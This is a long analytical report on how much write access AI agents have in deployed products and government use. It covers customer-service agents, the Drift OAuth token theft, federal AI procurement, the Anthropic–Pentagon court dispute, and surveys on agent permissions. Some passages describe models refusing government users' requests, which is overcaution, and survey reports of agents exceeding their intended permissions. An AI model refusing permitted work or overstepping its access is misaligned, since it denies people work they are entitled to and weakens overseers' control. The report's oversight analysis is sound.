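Kogan first used such scripts more widely, but found that they broke when customers did something unexpected. It now reserves them for tasks where a missed step has real consequences and leaves the rest to the model's reasoning. Its example of a task that needs no script is looking up an order's status. But Salesforce puts all of order management, including cancellations and address changes, in the less scripted group. Those actions change a customer's order, whereas the tightly scripted process ends by opening a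 case. Kogan may have other safeguards, such as an order system that blocks cancellation once a parcel has left the warehouse.

The Kogan case study gives conflicting figures. According to the headline and a line beneath it, the agent automates 67% of inquiries and the resolution rate rose from 6% to 67%. According to the body text, the agent handles about 50% of inquiries, and "true resolution" has risen from 6.2% at launch to about 20%.

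The 20% figure is the most credible. It counts only questions the agent answered fully enough that the customer didn't need to get in touch again, and Kogan checks it every month against its own data. It also fits the headline's claim that resolution tripled. If the 20% is a share of the inquiries the agent handles, the agent settles about one in ten of all inquiries Kogan receives.

Salesforce also reports that the agent takes 36,850 actions a week and automatically processes roughly 5,000 cases a month. That is about 32 actions per case, so many of the actions are probably small steps, such as looking up an order, or part of chats that never become cases. Neither figure separates reading records from changing them. Since most customers ask where their order is, cancellations and address changes may be a small part of the total.

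The restaurant booking service OpenTable put the same product, Agentforce, on its website in 2025 with hardly any write access. Salesforce's *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce* (2025) describes agents that answer questions from 1,500 help articles, without a login, and create tickets for staff. When a diner wants missing reward points added to an account, the agent passes the diner to a person. As of August 2025, the agent could not yet cancel reservations, though this was planned.

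OpenTable's agent for restaurants nevertheless resolved 73% of cases within three weeks of its launch, according to Salesforce. The two companies probably define resolution differently, and general questions are easier to resolve than a problem with a particular order. A high resolution rate therefore doesn't show that an agent has much access, since OpenTable's agent could reach 73% without being able to change reservations.

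### Klarna's assistant from 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, made some of the earliest and best-known claims about AI in customer service. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the company's February 2024 announcement. Klarna's assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time employees and that customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

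The announcement lists refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes among the subjects the assistant handled. Handling a refund could mean telling a customer when the money will arrive or changing how much the customer owes. Klarna counted conversations, so its count doesn't measure how many accounts the assistant changed.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that its approach to AI had led to "lower quality" and that the company was recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025). Customer Experience Dive describes a pilot in which remote staff would take the harder cases. One aim was to replace the thousands of workers Klarna employed through outside contractors.

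Klarna kept the assistant, and its correction was about the quality of service and the need for people in difficult cases. Some headlines treated the correction as a retreat from AI, which Siemiatkowski rejected in an August 2025 interview summarised by OODA Loop. He said the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people, and that Klarna was giving it more to do. In November he raised the equivalent to 853 employees and put the savings at $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025).

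The staff equivalents do not fit well with the volumes. They work out to about 3,300 conversations a month for each of 700 full-time employees in early 2024, and about 1,600 errands for each of 800 by August 2025. Klarna may have changed what it counts, or the assistant may have taken on longer tasks. Those tasks could be changing accounts rather than answering questions, but they could equally be longer explanations, such as why Klarna had rejected someone for certain services, which the assistant could not explain at launch.

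Coverage in 2026 still relies on the older numbers. Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, describes a mix of AI and human staff in June and repeats the figures of 1.3 million inquiries and 800 employees. In February, Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since 2022 and credited AI-enabled productivity. That figure covers the whole company, so it does not measure the assistant's work.

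On 17 November 2026, Klarna announced a personal assistant that makes purchases, returns and bookings for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage. It builds on Klarna's shopping assistant, not its customer service assistant. According to *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (2026), the German version of Klarna's announcement, it also drafts email replies for the customer to approve.

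An agent that does all this would need to make changes at many companies besides Klarna. Only a small group of early users has the new assistant so far, and others can join a waiting list. Klarna had 122 million active customers in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026), so very few of them have given the assistant any access yet.

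### The theft of Drift's tokens

A company that connects an agent to its customer records may also be trusting the vendor to keep the agent's credentials safe. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that other companies put on their websites. Many of those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce and other systems, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

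In August 2025, thieves used these tokens to copy data from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of organisations. The campaign lasted about ten days, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. People carried out the theft, so the case is evidence of how far one vendor's standing access reached, not of how an AI agent behaves.

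Google's threat intelligence researchers published the main account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), on 26 August. It dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves retrieved cases, accounts, users and opportunities. A sales chatbot may need some of these records to find out which salesperson looks after a visitor's company, but it is harder to see why it would need a whole archive of support cases.

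The thieves then searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS. Larsen and colleagues believe this was the thieves' main purpose. If employees or customers have written a password into a record, access to a CRM system can therefore lead to systems that the agent's own token could not open. Any agent that reads support cases may come across such credentials, much as the agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file.

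Google said Salesforce's core platform was not at fault. The platform accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid. The thieves' requests appeared in Salesforce logs under the account Drift used to connect, as did the chatbot's normal work, so a company had to distinguish the two by what the requests did. Google advised companies to check their logs for unusual activity by that account.

In September, Salesloft said in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that intruders had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and had then taken customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain how the intruders had got into the GitHub account.

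The effects varied among the 700 organisations. The software company Elastic, a Drift customer, investigated and found that nobody had reached its Salesforce data, but that Drift's email connection had exposed one email account.

### How the companies withdrew Drift's access

Removing all of Drift's access required action by several companies. Field Effect, a security company, reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and began cancelling tokens the next day. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that Drift itself was later shut down.

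| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What ended |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | All of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, including those that fetch new tokens |
| 20 August or soon after | Salesforce | Drift's listing in Salesforce's app store, and then every connection between Salesforce and Salesloft's products |
| About 28 August | Google | Drift's tokens for email, and the connection between Drift and Google's office software |
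| Early September | Salesloft | Drift as a whole, including the chatbots on customers' websites |

Salesloft and Salesforce could take the first step quickly because they had central control of the Salesforce tokens. They could cancel every Drift customer's tokens at once, without waiting for hundreds of administrators, but by then the theft had been going on for up to 12 days.

The email tokens stayed valid longer because they gave access to a different company's systems. The thieves had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts, but Google confirmed this only on 28 August. It then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as stolen. Each customer had to replace the credentials for its connected services one by one, and a company without a list of those services would have had to compile one during the incident.

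Withdrawing the access also stopped the service that depended on it. When Salesloft took Drift offline, Drift's chatbots disappeared from customers' websites, including those of companies whose data nobody had accessed. Salesloft's other products were back sooner. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that Salesloft had restored its own connection to Salesforce, and that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, had verified that Salesloft's systems were separate from Drift's.

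## Government purchases of AI models

A government that buys an AI model may be buying chat accounts for its staff, access to a model for building software, or an agent that works inside an official system. It has not necessarily connected the model to anything. By contrast, hundreds of companies had connected Drift to their customer records, so the thieves who stole Drift's tokens could copy those records.

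Suppose a state office licenses food trucks. With a **chat account**, a clerk can paste in an application and ask for a summary, but still enters the decision in the licensing system. With **model access**, the office's programmers can write software that sends each application to a model and shows the clerk the answer. That software can change records in the licensing system only if the office has given it an account there. An **agent in the workflow** has its own account in the licensing system and can mark an application complete, write to the applicant or refuse the licence.

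Most of the US purchases described here are for chat accounts or model access, which do not by themselves permit an AI system to change official records.

A product can gain new features after an agency has bought it. Claude for Government, which Anthropic made generally available on 30 September 2026, includes what the company calls agentic work capabilities as well as chat. Anthropic also offers early access to Claude Code and to a version of Claude for Microsoft's office software, according to *Claude for Government is now generally available*. An agency that subscribed for chat may therefore find a coding agent in the same product. The agent still needs a credential from the agency before it can change anything there.

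### OneGov prices and terms

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other US federal agencies. Under its OneGov programme, it negotiates one price for the whole government. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. The offer lasted a year and covered the whole executive branch workforce, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). The earlier government price was $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

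Six days later, GSA (2025) announced a deal that offered Claude for "just $1" to all three branches of government, including Congress and the courts. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) describes the price as $1 per user rather than per agency. At that price, accounts for 3.5 million employees would cost $3.5 million, which is still small in a federal budget.

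When these terms ended, both companies stopped selling access at a nominal price and began charging by use. OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. Anthropic extended its first deal to 31 October and announced a replacement on 27 October. Both companies now give governments a percentage discount on their normal rates for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Neither agreement requires a minimum purchase.

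The other developers still charge nominal prices. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that Google's offer would expire on 15 November, but GSA has since listed it at the same price until February. The terms below come from GSA's *Buy SI*, as updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the site's term for AI.)

| Product | Price | Until | Who can buy |
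|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
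| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing service, said in the agency's announcement of the OpenAI deal that the first offers let agencies try the technology before a lengthy purchase. She said charging by use was the next step because agencies were making AI part of their regular operations. Wilkinson describes the same change less favourably, saying that agencies are dealing with a dependence on promotional prices.

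The new pricing also affects what an agency pays for agents. Under the $1 deals, an agency paid the same however much its staff used the product. An agent usually needs far more tokens than a chat because its harness sends text back to the model after every tool call. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner's warning that such bills are hard to predict, and a Forrester analyst's observation that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. The bills would be better evidence of use than the number of accounts, if agencies published them.

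GSA advises agencies buying AI products to ask what data they can share with a product, how the vendor protects that data and where it is stored. It also recommends starting with a small group of users and setting usage limits. The advice does not include a question about what the product will be able to change.

### Savings, ceilings and spending

The largest sums in these announcements are savings. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, about twice the old price of a ChatGPT account, so the total probably includes several products per person or is based on higher list prices. It may also include accounts that agencies would never have bought at full price. Some of the employees with access may never have used the tools.

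Payments under the first deals must have been tiny. At $1 per agency, several hundred agencies would have paid OpenAI several hundred dollars in total, so spending in that year does not indicate how much the government used ChatGPT.

The new agreements could cost much more. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its discounts will save governments $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% reduction, governments would pay $1.5 billion for Claude usage that would normally cost $2.5 billion. The savings figure is a forecast, and no agency has to buy anything.

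Anthropic also reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. Weekly users of Claude for Government have risen about eightfold since February 2026, and use across civilian federal agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. The company does not give the starting numbers, so readers cannot work out how many users there are. The growth figures also combine every kind of use, from drafting emails to running a coding agent.

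Military contracts usually have a ceiling, the most the government may pay, which headlines often treat as the price. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, one of several developers it signed with that year, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The public court record of Anthropic's later dispute with the department includes the ceiling but not how much the department had spent when the relationship broke down, seven months into the term.

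### How the military used Claude

The record comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. It sets out facts that neither side disputes. (The order follows the Trump administration in calling the Defense Department the Department of War.)

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had built with it. Cancelling the July 2025 agreement would therefore have left the military's other means of access to Claude in place.

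The department had also vetted Anthropic, which received a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025, GSA and the department approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified government data.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to a Nextgov headline shown alongside Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The number does not show whether any agent on the platform can change a military record. Lin notes that Claude can act as an agent when given tools, but the undisputed facts do not list the tools it had on military systems.

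Anthropic could not halt the military's agents by cutting off the model. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic's role ended when it delivered a model to the department or a contractor. After that, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A delivered model changes only when the customer replaces it with a newly trained one, which the cloud provider and the department test first.

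Anthropic's limits on military use were contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

### The order to stop using Claude

The dispute was about two of those terms. The department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

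On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

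Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic was to keep serving the department during the phase-out.

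The court record shows how quickly different parts of the government acted.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked staff access immediately |
| 27 February | GSA | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared platform for trying out AI |
| 2 March | Department of Health and Human Services | Told staff to look for dependencies on Claude and possible alternatives |
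| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| By the end of that week | Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems |
| 5 March | Defense Department | Told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Civilian agencies could switch off a chat product in hours or days because they had to do little more than block a website or close accounts. The department that relied on Claude most gave itself six months, until 1 September, to stop using it. Anthropic's lawyers emphasized the contradiction between this continued use and the department's declaration that the product was an unacceptable risk.

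The civilian shutdowns were not all immediate. Lin found that at least five agencies, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, had taken only interim steps. The Department of Health and Human Services was still finding out what depended on Claude three days after the president's order. An agency that had built Claude into its software would have needed longer to stop using it than one whose staff used it to summarise documents.

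### What replacement required

One Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts, and described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray".

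Contractors also said that some of their products contained work done with Claude's help, and that nobody had told them whether the ban covered it. A contractor that had used Claude Code to write part of a logistics program, for example, could uninstall the agent in a minute, but the agent's code would still be running. To replace that code, the contractor would first have to find it, and many commits written by agents aren't labeled as such.

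Any replacement for Claude would also need security testing and evaluation before the department could use it in operations, as every new version of Claude had. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the day the ban began. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

These accounts come from parties with something to gain. Anthropic had to show the court that the ban was harming it, and told Lin that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The contractors wanted the ban lifted. Their descriptions of disruption are plausible, but they did not publish how many systems contained Claude or what replacing it would cost.

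The test also stopped early, because on 26 March, 27 days after the president's order, Lin suspended the ban while the case continued. Her injunction let civilian agencies turn Claude back on and removed contractors' most urgent reason to drop it. It did not require the Defense Department to use Claude or prevent the department from lawfully switching suppliers.

Sources differ on how far the department had gone by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government argued in a later filing, which Lin cites, that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The filing is closer to the events, and the government was in a position to know, so at least some of the contracts probably survived. Lin's statement of the facts, written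 five days before the 180 days ended, includes the instruction to remove Claude but not how much the department had removed.

Meanwhile, some government agencies were adopting a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. In April, the company offered it to government partners for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA had begun deploying it.

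### Two courts and two laws

The department had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the challenges went to different courts.

Lin's court considered a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's written case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, and that the company might secretly build its moral and policy judgements into a model before delivery.

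Lin rejected this too. She found that the department had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Two days after his memorandum, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", which Lin cited as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. She ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim but left the department free to choose another vendor.

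The second challenge went directly to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 supply chain security law. On 8 April, the court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case, although it called the questions "novel and difficult", according to the order's text in Reason (2026). Because the two courts ruled differently, Anthropic could not take part in Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies. MeriTalk reports that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department but could use it elsewhere.

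On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

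The facts in the two rulings are mostly compatible, although the rulings seem to describe different products. As Lin found, Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it. But Anthropic trains the model, and training affects which requests the model will refuse. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin treated this as a fault that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix, while the appeals court saw refusals as part of the risk. A customer who puts any developer's agent into an important workflow depends on its training in the same way.

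The judges disagreed mainly about who should weigh that risk. The majority held that the president and the secretary must weigh it, while Lin would not accept national security as a justification without evidence of a specific danger.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November, so the label remained in force and the military and its contractors still could not use Claude in Pentagon work.

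Civilian agencies, by contrast, have moved back toward using Anthropic's models. GSA dropped them on the day of the president's order but signed the new agreement eight months later. Wilkinson describes the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid, and links to reports of a sole-source award (a contract without competition) from the Department of Health and Human Services, which had announced in March that it would disable Claude.

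### Agents that can change government systems

The best-documented public-sector agents with write access work on software rather than on citizens' records. Anthropic's October announcement describes two.

Utah gave Claude Code to 34 developers in 10 state agencies for a four-week pilot. Within half an hour, 80% had it working, and by the end 71% reported saving at least 20 hours. Running with its users' permissions, Claude Code could probably change anything those developers could, including the code of systems that hold public records.

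In the second case, a federal security team used Claude Mythos to find and patch a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical production system. The work took about two days. A human security test had missed the flaw the month before. Anthropic does not name the agency or say whether the model installed the patch or wrote it for an engineer to install. Only installing it would require write access to the live system.

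The table also includes Claude on military systems, where the record is best on withdrawal and weakest on what the model could change.

| Question | Utah's coding pilot | Federal security team | Claude in the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the agent change? | Agency code, and probably anything else the developer could change | Possibly one critical production system | Not public |
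| Under whose identity did it act? | Normally the developer's | Not public | Not public |
| For how long? | At least four weeks | About two days for this repair | From 2024, with removal due by September 2026 |
| What waited for approval? | Depends on the settings and each agency's rules for merging code | Not public | The department decided. Anthropic approved nothing |
| How much was the access used? | 34 developers, with no count of changes | One reported patch | No published count |
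| Who could withdraw it? | The state, or Anthropic by ending the service | The agency | The department and its contractors, but not Anthropic |

Details of an agent's access are often not public, even for cases that the vendor chose to advertise. The Defense Department has good reasons for secrecy, but Utah's pilot involves ordinary state software. Knowing which repositories the agent could reach, and whether a second person had to approve its changes, would be much more informative than knowing the hours saved.

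Other examples in the announcement sound like agent work but may have involved little or no write access. A state IT director used Claude Code to document 12 old code repositories, which mostly requires reading them. One state's chief information officer said Claude helped the team respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of two to three days. "Respond" could mean that the agent isolated infected machines, or that it read the logs and told a person what to do. Write access was more clearly involved when a state developer moved nearly 900 functions to a new software framework in two days instead of the planned month.

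Anthropic says agencies use Claude to solve problems with backlogs, records and forms, among others, but none of its examples is an agent that decides a benefit claim, issues a licence or edits a taxpayer's file. The closest match on GSA's price list is a category of automated contact centre products, which every level of government can buy. These are the public-sector counterpart of Kogan's customer service agent. Whether one can change a caller's record depends on the product and how the agency sets it up. The listing doesn't include the products' permissions or the number of agencies that have bought one.

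A mistake in a case record can also do harm that a correction does not undo. If the food truck office's agent wrongly refused a licence, the owner might lose a season's income before anyone looked at the file.

### Advice from CISA and allied agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). Its partners were the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement describes agents as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments. The NSA had published its own notice a day earlier (NSA, 2026), around the time news reports said it was deploying Mythos.

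The guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes its advice that, until methods of securing and testing agents mature, deployers should plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the main dangers as weaknesses inherited from language models, more points for an attacker to target, and reduced accountability. It reports that organisations should build in security controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks before extending an agent's use.

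The licensing office might first let the agent flag incomplete applications, then let it ask applicants for missing documents, and leave refusals to a clerk. The office would add write access at each step only after seeing how the agent handled the previous one. AWS took a similar approach with DevOps Agent.

The advice on reversibility would have helped at PocketOS, but it is less useful against the dependence on one supplier that the Pentagon dispute exposed. An agency can make all its agent's actions reversible and still have no second supplier ready when it has to give up the model.

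The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also advises organisations to consider the whole range of solutions for repetitive work, some of which may carry less risk than an agent. It suggests, for example, reducing or abolishing low-value processes. If the licensing office asks food truck owners for a form that nobody uses, it could stop asking for the form instead of giving an agent permission to process it.

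## How common such access is across products and organisations

Most of the deployments described so far became known because a vendor advertised them, a court examined them or something went wrong, so they may be unusual. A catalogue of popular agent products can show whether other products offer similar access, and surveys and measurements of organisations can show how many customers use it.

### What 30 agent products can do

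Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidate products for the 2025 AI Agent Index, the source of the HubSpot Breeze case study, and kept 30. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, on matters such as its tools, approval settings and safety tests, as they stood on 31 December 2025.

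The Index is based on public documents, websites and demonstrations, along with corrections from developers, and did not include tests of how the agents behave. Each company had four weeks to check its entry, but only four companies offered substantive comments. The Index therefore records what companies disclose, which may differ from what their products do.

To qualify for the Index, a product had to be able to change its environment, which in practice meant having write access to a computer and being able to choose its own tools. All 30 products therefore have write access, and the Index cannot show how common it is. Products also had to be open to the public, handle general tasks, and either be popular or come from a major developer. The Index excludes GitHub Copilot because Copilot only writes code. Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent would probably also fail the general-task requirement,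 so the Index misses some agents with especially powerful access.

The Index is more useful for comparing what the products change and how people control them. Agents on eight of the 13 business platforms update records in customer databases. Kogan's agent therefore does an ordinary job for this kind of product, although the count does not measure how many customers have turned the feature on.

On six of the 30 products, agents can run without human involvement once a business has deployed them. An event such as a new email or a database change triggers them. The six are Glean, Gemini Enterprise, IBM's watsonx, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI's AgentKit. The true number is probably higher, because the same study describes Breeze agents that start automatically and work without approval, but doesn't include Breeze in the six. Five products, including the browser agents Comet and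 Browser Use, give users no easy way to step in before the agent finishes.

Twenty products document a way to pause or stop the agent, but Breeze, watsonx, n8n and Alibaba's Mobile-Agent do not. Watsonx and n8n are also among the six products whose agents can run with nobody involved. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Even a good stop button ends only the current job and leaves the agent's credential valid.

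Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 products. The share of empty fields was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. A safeguard may exist even where a field is empty, since a company may test its agent privately or share the results only with customers. But a buyer who relies on public documents has little information about safety. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

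### Two surveys and what they asked

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) is one of the most detailed surveys of agents' access. The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions (Baron, 2026).

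Illumio, whose software limits which of a company's systems can connect to one another, published a larger survey in October of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) gives a fuller version of the main question.

| Survey | Figure | What respondents reported |
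|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 85% | Did not report that agents are absent from their production environments |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 68% | Could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 74% | Agreed that agents often get more access than they need (53% somewhat, 21% strongly) |
| Illumio | 70% | Let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago |
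| Illumio | 49% | Could see and audit every action an agent takes |

The 85% figure comes from subtracting the 15% who reported no agents in production. But 18% answered another question by saying they used no agents at all. An organisation without agents cannot have them in production, so the figure should be 82% at most. The difference is small, but some respondents must have misread a question or answered carelessly. Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample, each percentage could be off by six or seven points.

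The 68% includes everyone who did not choose the most confident answer, so it would count a security manager who can usually tell an agent's actions from a colleague's. The report's summary omits the word "very", which makes the problem sound worse.

The 74% were giving an opinion about agents in general, and most agreed only somewhat. Respondents' answers about their own organisations are more useful. Asked how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system, 19% answered "often" and 33% "sometimes". Asked which identity their agents use, 43% named a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose several answers because many organisations use more than one method.

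A company counts towards Illumio's 70% if it lets AI make even one new kind of decision without sign-off, so its agents may still need approval for other decisions. The garden-tool shop would count if it used to approve every price change and now approves only those above 10%, as would a company that has just let an agent restart its servers unsupervised. The question also covers all "AI", including software that is not an agent.

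The 49% figure is based on a demanding standard, since one untraceable action is enough to fail it. When Illumio asked whether respondents had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 84% said yes. The results therefore look reassuring or worrying depending on how the question is worded.

Some of Illumio's narrower questions are more informative. Lagonsin reports that 29% of respondents are comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision and 26% are comfortable letting it grant or revoke access permissions, though they may not allow it in practice. Of the 56% of respondents who had become more willing to accept cyber risk, 47% permit autonomous AI actions in production. That is at least 26% of the whole sample, since some of the other respondents may permit them too.

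### Why the surveys disagree

Security vendors pay for many of these surveys, and the results tend to show a need for what they sell. The Aembit survey finds weak management of agents' identities, and Illumio's report recommends limiting what agents can reach. Zenity, which sells security and governance for agents, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), in which 53% of organisations reported that agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes".

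Even if every respondent answered honestly, a sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask and how they group the answers. For example, Illumio found that 76% of organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or "warning sign", a broad category that includes risky recommendations from an AI system, even if nobody followed them.

Respondents can also only report what they believe. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security company. It found that 94% were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Seven months earlier, 74% of the Alliance's respondents had agreed that agents often get too much access. The two results are compatible if people think that excess access is mainly a problem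 at other companies, but neither survey checked what the agents could do.

In the same survey, Cequence reports that only 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempts an action. Most rely on periodic reviews or on permissions set once and never revisited. Companies had also paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those agents had real credentials that nobody removed.

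Survey estimates of how many organisations use agents also vary. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Cisco's *Agentic AI Infographic* (2026) puts the share deploying them in production at 5%. That figure excludes tests and limited use, whereas the Alliance's 85% includes companies with just one small agent. A Rubrik-supported study by Economist Enterprise can't be used to estimate adoption, because all of its 804 respondents already had agents running.

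The unclear meaning of "agent" also makes it hard to measure how common such access is. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Respondents reported whether their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The share who said yes was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for tools that write text or code, and 56% for each of three other categories.

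These categories differ greatly. Predictive analytics may only forecast next month's sales, while process automation has existed for years and often follows a fixed script. It would be surprising if almost the same share of each worked unsupervised. Respondents may have given a general impression of their company's AI rather than describing particular systems.

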